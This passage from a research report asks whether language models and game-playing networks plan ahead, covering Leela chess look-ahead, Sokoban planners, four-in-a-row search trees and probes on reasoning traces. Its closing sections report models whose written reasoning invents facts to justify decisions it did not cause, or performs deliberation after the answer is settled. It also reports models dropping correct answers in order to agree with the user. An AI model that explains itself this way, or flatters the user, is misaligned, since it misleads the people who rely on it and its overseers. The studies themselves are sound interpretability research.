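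The researchers first trained a network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often codes *a* and *b* occur together, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each occurs overall. If the two sets are unrelated, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The total depends on how the network compresses the activations, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

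They applied this to small models they had trained themselves. One group of models learned to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mainly on the last few. In these models, the activations from the opening of a sentence carried the most information about the next token and only about a fifth as much about the token ten positions ahead.

Another group of models learned to find paths. Each prompt was a shuffled list of links between numbered points, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. A wrong first step ruins the route, so looking ahead helps. In these models, the activations from the prompt remained informative about later points. On routes with two points between start and goal, they were more informative about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to how a person might work backwards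 from the goal.

Every path problem had two correct routes and one false one, which shared no intermediate points. For the problems a model solved, the researchers measured how much information its activations contained about the correct route it hadn't used. On the shorter routes, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the false one. On the longer routes, the ratio was 1.45, and these models solved only 60 per cent of the problems. Models trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85 per cent of the longer problems, with a ratio of 1.82.

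An adviser that plans would need to look several steps ahead and keep track of more than one option, and these models show signs of doing both. But they had learned only to find paths, and the horizon tests didn't include ordinary prose. A model can also keep track of an alternative without weighing it. Both routes were correct, so comparing them wouldn't have improved the model's answer, whereas the bakery owner's options are not equally good.

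The contrast between the grammar and the paths explains why the eight-token limit isn't a fixed property of language models. They seem to look as far ahead as their training rewarded. It is unclear how strongly training on ordinary prose rewards looking ahead, since a writer can usually finish a paragraph from almost anywhere in the middle.

### Answers that appear only at the end

Looking ahead can help reasoning models more, because their traces can run to thousands of tokens and end in an answer that is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in a trace, across 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by trial and error on these tasks. They expected the smaller model to show the strongest planning, since its traces were short and decisive.

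The tasks differed greatly in how much Qwen3-32B needed its written reasoning. These are the percentages it answered correctly in five of them:

| Task | Random guessing | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a digit occur an odd or even number of times? | 50 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Does a route connect two points? | 50 | 45.4 | 96.6 |
| School maths problems, multiple choice | 20 | 49.0 | 97.9 |
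| Exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| Common-sense questions | 20 | 77.6 | 82.3 |

In the digit task, the model goes through a list and keeps count. With one step left, the probe's accuracy on the smaller model was still at chance, at 51 per cent, and after the last step it rose to 97 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51 to 94 per cent at the same point. The whole list was in the prompt, so either model could have worked out the answer early by looking one step ahead, but neither appears to have done so.

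In the route task, too, the answer became readable only once the trace had reached the second point or returned to its start without finding it. That fits the proofs about path-finding that Merrill and Sabharwal review, since the answer isn't in the activations until the steps are written out.

When a probe finds nothing, that is usually weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe can't decode. The evidence is stronger here because the same probe decoded the answer almost perfectly one step later.

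On common-sense and exam questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens of the trace, before any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a gist and doubt that it comes from a plan, because on almost every task the probe's early answer was right less often than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. If the model had already run through its reasoning in its activations, the early answer should have been right more often.

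The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a direct reply uses the whole network, while the probe reads a single layer imperfectly. The probe's limits alone could explain a modest gap. The much larger gap between the early reading and the answer after reasoning is harder to explain this way.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the model skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2 per cent of the common-sense questions and none of the digit problems. Its average accuracy over the 12 tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points, but a large fall was unlikely because it skipped its reasoning on only 2.8 per cent of all questions. For the common-sense questions where the model skipped its reasoning, that reasoning evidently made little difference to the answer.

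### An early leaning towards a recommendation

Suppose a probe could predict, from the activations at the end of the bakery owner's question, that the model would recommend moving. One explanation is that the model has already compared two years of the contract with two years in the new shop. That would be latent planning of the owner's actions, which the argument about advice depends on.

For models like these, it is not the most likely explanation. The comparison takes several multiplications and additions, each depending on the ones before, so it resembles a school maths problem. Qwen3-32B solved about half of such problems without written reasoning, even when it was shown the options. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these studies and can presumably do more in their activations, but how much more they do is an open question.

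The leaning could equally be a habit learned from the training data. If most of the advice there about rent increases favours moving, the model will lean that way whatever the hotel is offering. A probe trained on many such answers would detect the leaning and predict the recommendation well.

The early signal could also be a first guess that the model later justifies. When Dong and colleagues made models explain before choosing an option, probes could predict the choice before the explanation began. The explanation may then have been written to fit a choice that was already likely. A business owner who read three paragraphs about leases and customers could not tell whether they had led to the recommendation or been written to justify it.

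A model's first guess sometimes changes when it writes out its reasoning. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on the school maths problems by 49 percentage points, so it must have changed the answer to at least 49% of them. The gain on the common-sense questions was under five points. Everyday advice is probably more like the common-sense questions, because a plausible answer is available immediately and the wording doesn't call for a calculation.

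An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only the one-off cost of moving. If it rises from $12,000 to $20,000, moving brings in $34,000 over two years, less than the contract's $36,000, so the owner should sign. Standard advice about rent increases is the same in both versions, so habit would be a poor explanation if the early leaning switched from moving to signing as the cost passed $18,000, where the two options are equal. None of these studies tried anything like this with advice.

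## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing network

Changing one detail and checking whether the choice changes accordingly is much easier in chess than in business advice. Moving one pawn to a different square can turn the best move into a blunder, much as a higher one-off cost would make moving premises the worse option for the bakery owner. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) names two advantages of chess over language: researchers can list every legal move, and strong chess programs can supply the right answer for any position.

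### A network that moves without searching

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search. The search explores possible continuations of the game, while the network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the part of the network that suggests moves, called the policy network, without the search. The policy network takes in a position, processes it once through 15 layers, and gives every legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

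The policy network is a transformer, like the networks behind chatbots, but it isn't a language model. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each layer updates every square's activations using those of all the others. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that if Leela represents a future move, it does so in the activations at one of that move's two squares.

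Leela's developers trained this network to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so each training example summarized the outcome of a lot of looking ahead. A network could learn to match these results without looking ahead itself, because the searching was already done. This possibility is the alternative to premise 4. If Leela does look ahead, then a quick mapping from situations to actions can include look-ahead. But the result is weaker evidence about networks that weren't trained to imitate a search.

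### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a best line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

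To find positions in which rules of thumb fail, the researchers used a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, as a stand-in for such rules. They kept a puzzle only if the weaker network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each of them at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the total, met these conditions.

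The results therefore apply to positions that seem to demand look-ahead and that Leela solves. They don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece, in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were generally much weaker when the two squares differed.

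### The square where the rook will land

For activation patching, the researchers made an altered copy of each position by moving one piece or by adding or removing a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

They measured the effect in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, patching even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the main example, the most important square was the altered one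 in the early layers, then h4, where the rook later lands, and in the last layers g6, where the knight moves first.

This shows that Leela relies on something stored at h4, but not that it represents a rook arriving there. Better evidence comes from the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares. One of the 360 heads often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set this single connection to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, cutting the single connection reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela must also have other ways of using the information.

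Many other heads follow the movements of a particular piece. For example, a rook head connects each square to those a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. For a rook, this hides what it could attack from its new square. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This experiment matters most for the argument about advice because it interferes with the consequences of a later step and changes the choice of the present one.

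The researchers also trained a probe to find the best move two turns ahead. Given the first move, it identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because each selected puzzle has a single best line. The patching and blocked-connection experiments indicate that Leela also uses this information.

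So Leela plans in these puzzles, in this report's sense of the word. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of moves at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) shows that the same network also represents moves further ahead, though less and less clearly. A probe located the fifth move's landing square less accurately than the third's. On the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, it did only slightly better than it would on a random network. The seventh move seems to be about the limit.

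The head that carries information from the third move back to the first also carries information back from some fifth and seventh moves. It responds most strongly when two consecutive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, as happens after a sacrifice, whether this pattern comes early or late in the line. The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Leela may have learned a general method reusable at each step, or a large set of tactical patterns. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

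To see whether Leela keeps track of alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for cases in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Only 609 met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. Some of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one raises others. The result is still informative because the line reaches the patched square only two turns later. A comparable result in a chatbot would be that disturbing its representation of the bakery's lower rent after a move made it recommend the hotel contract instead. But the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and each group that Cruz analysed contained only 36 to 111 puzzles.

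Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by breaking its activations down into features, as researchers have done with language models. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, and by less than 2 per cent when the network strongly favoured one move. The network seems to process rival moves largely in parallel, so it may compare them only when it converts their scores into probabilities.

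In one position, White's queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because Black's rook did not defend it. A feature that marks squares defended by the rook was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, so that the network treated the pawn as defended, the probability of the capture fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent.

Even without this interference, the network gave another move a slightly higher probability than an immediate checkmate. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 per cent. They traced the network's original choice to defensive features, which had shifted it towards a more cautious move.

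### Winning moves that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same chess network as Jenner and colleagues. They switched off everything the later layers add to find which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose with depth, from about 1,080 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, after layer 10 to about 2,270 for the full network. But in some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. They attribute thousands of these lost solutions to caution.

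Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela could find the rest of the winning line once it was given the first move. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate.

Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, the third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. They also cut the connection that carries information from the third move back to the first, using puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. The winning move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these cases. Look-ahead therefore helped to produce at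 least some of the solutions that Leela later discarded.

About 87 per cent of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. To measure this tendency, the researchers used formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position, such as king safety. The moves favoured by Leela's early and middle layers created more threats, while those favoured by its late layers did more to protect its own king. When the researchers steered the activations in layer 13 to make the network place less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

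That figure probably overstates how often caution had overridden a solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, even though these had no solution to override. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so a bolder network will find more of them, whatever made it miss them before. But it solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, and some of the difference is likely to come from solutions that a layer had already found.

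The mistakes don't come from a bad training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. Safe play is presumably right in most of the positions Leela saw in training, and Leela also favours it in the exceptions.

A language model giving advice could fail in the same way. It might represent the fact that the hotel contract rules out a move, and still recommend signing because most advice to struggling shops favours a guaranteed income. That recommendation would look the same as one made without looking ahead. Finding look-ahead inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's advice depends on that look-ahead.

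### Networks that learned to push boxes

Leela learned by imitating a search, but networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, have learned to plan without one to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a small network that learned the puzzle entirely by trial and error. The network runs its three layers three times before each step and carries its activations over to the next step, so it can keep working on a plan as it plays.

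Bush and colleagues counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to read from the network's activations which way it would next push a box from each square. These predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the network represented the long one as its plan. The network pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer. When they altered its representation of where it would walk, it took the long way in at least 90 per cent. Random alterations of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

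In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The paper distinguishes having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means producing several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. It reports strong evidence that the network has a plan but very little that it searches, since the researchers couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was. The network sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changes faster while it does so, and it solves more levels when given extra time.

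*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same kind of network, found that the network builds its plan by extending routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over. This is a form of backtracking, even if the network never scores a finished plan. Erasing the network's memory of these routes reduced the rate at which it solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for erasing its other stored information.

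These results weaken one explanation of Leela's look-ahead, which is that a network learns to look ahead only by copying a search. Trial and error can be enough if short-sighted moves lead to failure, as they do in Sokoban. Developers also train reasoning models partly by trial and error, but those models can plan in writing too, so the Sokoban networks aren't evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro solved its Sokoban tasks.

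### From chess positions to written advice

Leela shows that a transformer can look several turns ahead in a single pass and use the result. The language models behind current chatbots are far larger, so their fixed amount of computation per token can't be what stops them from doing the same over short distances.

The chess result doesn't settle whether language models look ahead when they give advice. The rules of chess are the same in every game, so one set of rook heads is useful in millions of positions. The link between a lease and a bakery's profits is much less regular. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Chess also made the look-ahead easier to find, because each square has its own token and researchers could look for a future move at the token for its square. The bakery owner's question has no corresponding token for a future with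 lower rent.

Language models that play chess are a closer comparison. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in written records of real games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Karvonen could still use probes to read the current position from the model's activations and to edit its internal board. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviews this kind of research and lists piece positions and player strength among the things that such language models represent. It gives Leela as its example of a network that represents future moves.

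A model has to represent where the pieces are before it can compute what a move would lead to, but representing the position isn't look-ahead. For the bakery, the equivalent would be representing the rent, the terms of the contract and the cost of moving. A model could represent all three correctly and never combine them into a forecast.

Karvonen's model also estimated the players' skill, which helped it predict their next moves. When Karvonen added a vector representing skill to the model's activations, its win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6. The model had been playing worse than it could, presumably because it had learned to predict the moves of ordinary players, including their mistakes. A language model trained on ordinary business advice might likewise give the owner a typical adviser's answer when it could give a better one.

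Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models lost correct answers much as Leela loses checkmates. The right answer was readable in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it because the prompt contained false examples or the model tended to agree with the user. In actual games, Leela's search can correct many such mistakes, but a chatbot that answers immediately has no comparable search. If the bakery owner says she is keen to sign the hotel contract, a model could recommend signing even though its middle layers had favoured the move.

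## Whether written look-ahead decides the choice

A reasoning model can look ahead in writing, roughly as Leela's search does. But its reasoning trace can describe consequences without this affecting the answer, in which case the choice is still myopic.

The risk that written look-ahead won't affect the choice is smaller in formal planning, where the steps a model works out become its answer and a program checks every one. In a board game, the player announces only the next move, and its predictions about later moves may not affect that choice. Advice is more like the board game, because the owner receives a recommendation and has to trust that it was based at least partly on the model's forecasts.

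### Search trees from 9,696 traces

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go in any empty cell. They avoided chess and Go because both are so common in training data that a model might recall moves from it.

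Twenty-seven models played a tournament, with four games between every pair. For 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi and produced 9,696 readable traces.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered making, the second the replies it expected from its opponent, the third its own answers to those replies, and so on. GPT-5 included only moves that the trace named. A person also built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's trees matched these exactly in 75 per cent of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

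The trees were shallow, with the longest line of play in a trace averaging 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as a move. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A depth of 1 means that the trace covered the model's own options but no replies. The 140 traces the annotator read contained about 5.7 first moves per turn but only about 1.3 replies.

People who know the game look further ahead than the models. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) used a game of this kind to test whether skilled players plan more steps ahead, and Chen and colleagues report its estimates as 4 to 6 moves, rising with expertise. The human estimate comes from the moves people chose, so it reflects look-ahead that affected their play, whereas the models' figure of 1.78 counts all the look-ahead they wrote, whether or not they used it.

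### Three rules for scoring a move

To find out whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees, Chen and colleagues tested which of several rules best predicted the models' moves. Every rule scores positions with the same formula, which adds points for a player's pieces near the centre and lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's. The rules differ in which positions they score.

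Suppose a trace covers two moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the score falls to 1 after the opponent's best reply. Move B's position scores 3, and the score falls to 2 after the best reply.

Under the myopic rule, the player looks only at the position straight after its own move and picks A, by 5 to 3. Under the full-tree rule, the player follows each line to its end, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that hurts most, and carries the resulting score back to the first move. That favours B, by 2 to 1. The discounted rule mixes the two, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later position counts:

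score = (1 − γ) × score now + γ × score after the best reply

This comes to 5 − 4γ for A and 3 − γ for B. The two are equal when γ is 2/3, so the player chooses A below that value and B above it.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 5 | 3 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.25 | 4 | 2.75 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 | B |
| Full tree (γ = 1) | 1 | 2 | B |

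The bakery decision works the same way. Next month the contract brings in $4,500 and the plan to move brings in $3,000, but over two years the contract averages $1,500 a month and the move averages $1,750. An adviser who mixed the two figures in this way would recommend moving only if γ were above 6/7, so paying some attention to the future isn't enough to get this decision right.

Real players are less consistent than these rules, so Chen and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities. With scores of 5 and 3, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88 per cent. They then adjusted the weights in the scoring formula, and γ where it applied, until each rule predicted a given model's moves as accurately as possible.

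### The myopic rule predicts the moves best

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule did for 13 of the 14 models. The other model had too few usable trees. On turns where the rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers let γ vary, the best value was close to zero for every model.

They also checked whether their scoring formula, which came from research on human players, had skewed the result. With a more general formula, γ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. This slightly weakens the finding that γ is near zero for every model, but even a player with a γ of 0.44 would choose A in the example.

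The search trees helped predict the moves. Every rule that used them did better than a rule that scored every legal move and ignored the trace. But the trees helped mostly by showing which moves a model had considered at all.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the full-tree rule. Suppose a model works out the reply to A in its trace but mentions B only in passing. The full-tree rule then uses A's score after the reply, which is 1, and B's score before any reply, which is 3. B scores higher only because the model didn't work out a reply to it. If models examine the moves they are most likely to choose most closely, the full-tree rule will keep predicting the wrong move, even for a model that looked ahead and chose its move based on the result. The scoring formula adjusts for whose turn it is, which may correct part of this bias.

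A single discount factor could also hide occasional look-ahead. A model that ignored replies on most turns but followed a long line in a few critical positions would still get a factor near zero.

Even a player following the myopic rule takes some account of the future, because the scoring formula gives a lower score to a move that leaves the opponent with three in a line and an open end. The player can therefore avoid losing on the next turn without imagining the opponent's move. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more games.

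### Removing parts of a trace

A model's trace can predict its moves without causing them. To test for causation, Chen and colleagues cut text out of three models' traces, gave each model its own shortened trace, and made it choose a move immediately. Before the cuts, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead the reasoning went.

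They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could have repeated the decision from them. Removing only these paragraphs changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of moves that changed for each of the three models when they removed more.

| Also removed | From the discussion of the chosen move | From the longest discussion of another move |
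|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| All except text about the first step | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| The same, but with text about later steps restored too | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting the trace's discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. But restoring only the paragraphs about that move, without any replies, brought back nearly all the original choices. Restoring text about later steps made a further difference of at most 2.1 percentage points.

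This test doesn't depend on the scoring formula, so it avoids the bias against the full-tree rule. But a model may work through several replies and then write a verdict, such as that a certain square looks strong. That paragraph names only the first move, so it counts as text about the first step, even though look-ahead may have produced it. The experiment therefore shows that the models didn't need to reread their forecasts once they had written down a verdict, but not whether the forecasts had shaped the verdict. If they usually had, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did, so the two tests together make a stronger case than either does alone.

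The first row of the table also shows that the models chose the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model, even after everything in the trace favouring that move was removed. They could still read the board and the rest of the trace, which was often enough to lead them to the same choice.

### More reasoning still wins more games

The written reasoning may still have helped. Models with larger search trees tended to win more games, both overall and within model families. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which Chen and colleagues entered at two levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, the same model built larger trees and won more often.

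The gain seems to come from considering more moves. Across the 14 models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, and depth added nothing once the researchers controlled for that number. They can't separate the two very precisely, because the sample is small and models that consider more first moves also tend to look further ahead. But the result fits the pruning test. A player that compares ten moves by their immediate results will often beat one that compares three, even if neither looks any further.

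The same could be true of advice. A model that reasons for longer about the bakery may think of subletting half the shop or asking the landlord to phase in the increase. Its answer would improve even if it predicted the consequences of the hotel contract no better. Benchmark scores have risen with reasoning effort on many multi-step problems, but higher scores alone aren't enough to show whether the model is looking further ahead.

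### Small models that learned tic-tac-toe

Trial-and-error training might produce look-ahead in language models, since it did in the networks that learned Sokoban. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested this with three small language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models to write some reasoning about a tic-tac-toe position and then name the best move. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them.

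Training raised the share of positions in which the largest model chose a best move from 8 per cent to about 76 per cent. The model did almost equally well on positions it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised the ones it was trained on. In full games, it drew all 16 of its matches against one commercial model.

Nagar and Tan then used probes to find out what training had changed inside this model. The probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as whether the player had a guaranteed win or had to block, the probes scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had become far better at choosing moves, but its activations held no more readable information about strategy.

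The model's skill also depended on how the board was presented. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. When they rotated or reflected a board, which makes no difference to the game, the model chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time.

This study's probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss a strategy that it worked out in its trace. The traces are more informative. In one position, the model correctly chose the centre square, which completed the middle row and won the game, but its reasoning justified the move by citing a diagonal on which the opponent already had a piece.

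In another trace, the model wrote out a plan to take a certain square, force its opponent to block in the centre, and then win. The opponent already occupied the centre, so the plan was impossible. Nagar and Tan count the move as good because no move was better, but only two squares were free and the opponent could win after either.

They suggest that the training is partly responsible, since it rewarded the right move regardless of the reasoning before it. The models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not carry over to larger ones. But it does show that a model can learn to write plans and to choose well without the plans causing the good choices.

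### Why a model might ignore its own forecasts

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the myopic choices. One is that the models can't carry out the steps needed to use a search tree, which are to find the score at the end of each line, carry it back through every reply, and compare the results. In a trace, those scores are scattered over thousands of tokens, and a model may be unable to combine them. Another explanation is that the models have learned shortcuts, such as responding to the most obvious threat on the board.

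A third possibility is that models choose better moves by ignoring their forecasts. Errors build up along a line of play, so a model that relied on its deeper forecasts might do worse than one that judged only the next position. A model trained by trial and error could learn to give less weight to forecasts that had led to bad moves. The tic-tac-toe traces show pieces in the wrong places, which makes this explanation plausible for small models.

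Chen and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. An experimenter could do so by putting correct forecasts into a trace and telling the model that they are reliable. The model has to be told because one that had learned to distrust its own forecasts might otherwise go on ignoring them, just as one that couldn't combine them would.

The defence is weaker for the bakery. The contract explicitly requires the owner to stay for two years, and a current model can easily do the remaining arithmetic. A model that gave this consequence less weight would be carrying over caution from cases where its forecasts were poor.

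Chen and colleagues also suggest that models can go on writing deeper lines that make no difference to their choices because they face little pressure to stop. People, by contrast, find thinking ahead tiring, so they have a reason to stop when it doesn't help.

People also choose by the next position when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each. A simulated player that looked one step ahead predicted their moves better than one that looked about five steps ahead, and it best explained play in 37 of 41 games. The contrast Chen and colleagues draw is therefore with experienced players. Most bakery owners have never had their rent doubled, and they may well reason about it the way people reason about a new game.

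All the evidence on search trees comes from one game, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Four-in-a-row may reward a wide search more than other problems do, because a player who notices every open line of three will avoid most quick defeats. The models also had to read the board from a compressed string of letters and digits, which probably made long sequences of moves harder to follow. The researchers couldn't read the full traces of most of the strongest models in the tournament. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has published the same analysis of them.

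### Reasons that follow the choice

Some forecasts in a reasoning trace may support an answer the model already favoured rather than decide it. Probes can sometimes predict a model's answer before it starts reasoning, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) went further and interfered with the early preference in two small reasoning models, which had to decide whether to use a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one.

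Researchers steered models towards or away from using a tool, using a direction taken from activations recorded before any reasoning. This reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available could change the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

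The model's trace contained no sign of the interference. Two other language models classified how the traces had changed. For one model that the researchers had pushed towards using tools, the two judges agreed on 58 reversals. In 53 of these, the trace justified the new decision with invented facts or intentions, so a reader would have found reasons for the decision but not its actual cause. An artificial push is a harsh test, and many decisions did not change under it.

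How often this happens without interference seems to depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers as it worked through multiple-choice questions. In 215 of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident from the first step to the last, while the model kept writing as if it were still deciding. On difficult science questions, the probe's accuracy rose gradually, at about the same rate as the text revealed the answer. Some of the visible doubt was probably real, since changes of mind and second thoughts were about twice as frequent in the traces where the probe was less confident.

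*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that partway through a trace, a probe may be detecting the option the model is about to mention rather than the one it will finally choose. In some cases, the decision clearly forms during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the end of the prompt. With reasoning switched on, the decision was hard to read until near the end of the trace.

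Written text can also change a decision that has nearly settled. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that moved around a small grid to collect a key and open a door. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. The researchers then gave it one position together with reasoning it had written about another, where it had chosen a different move. When they made it choose at once, it gave the move that fitted that reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and its original move for the position it was given 13 to 17 per cent.

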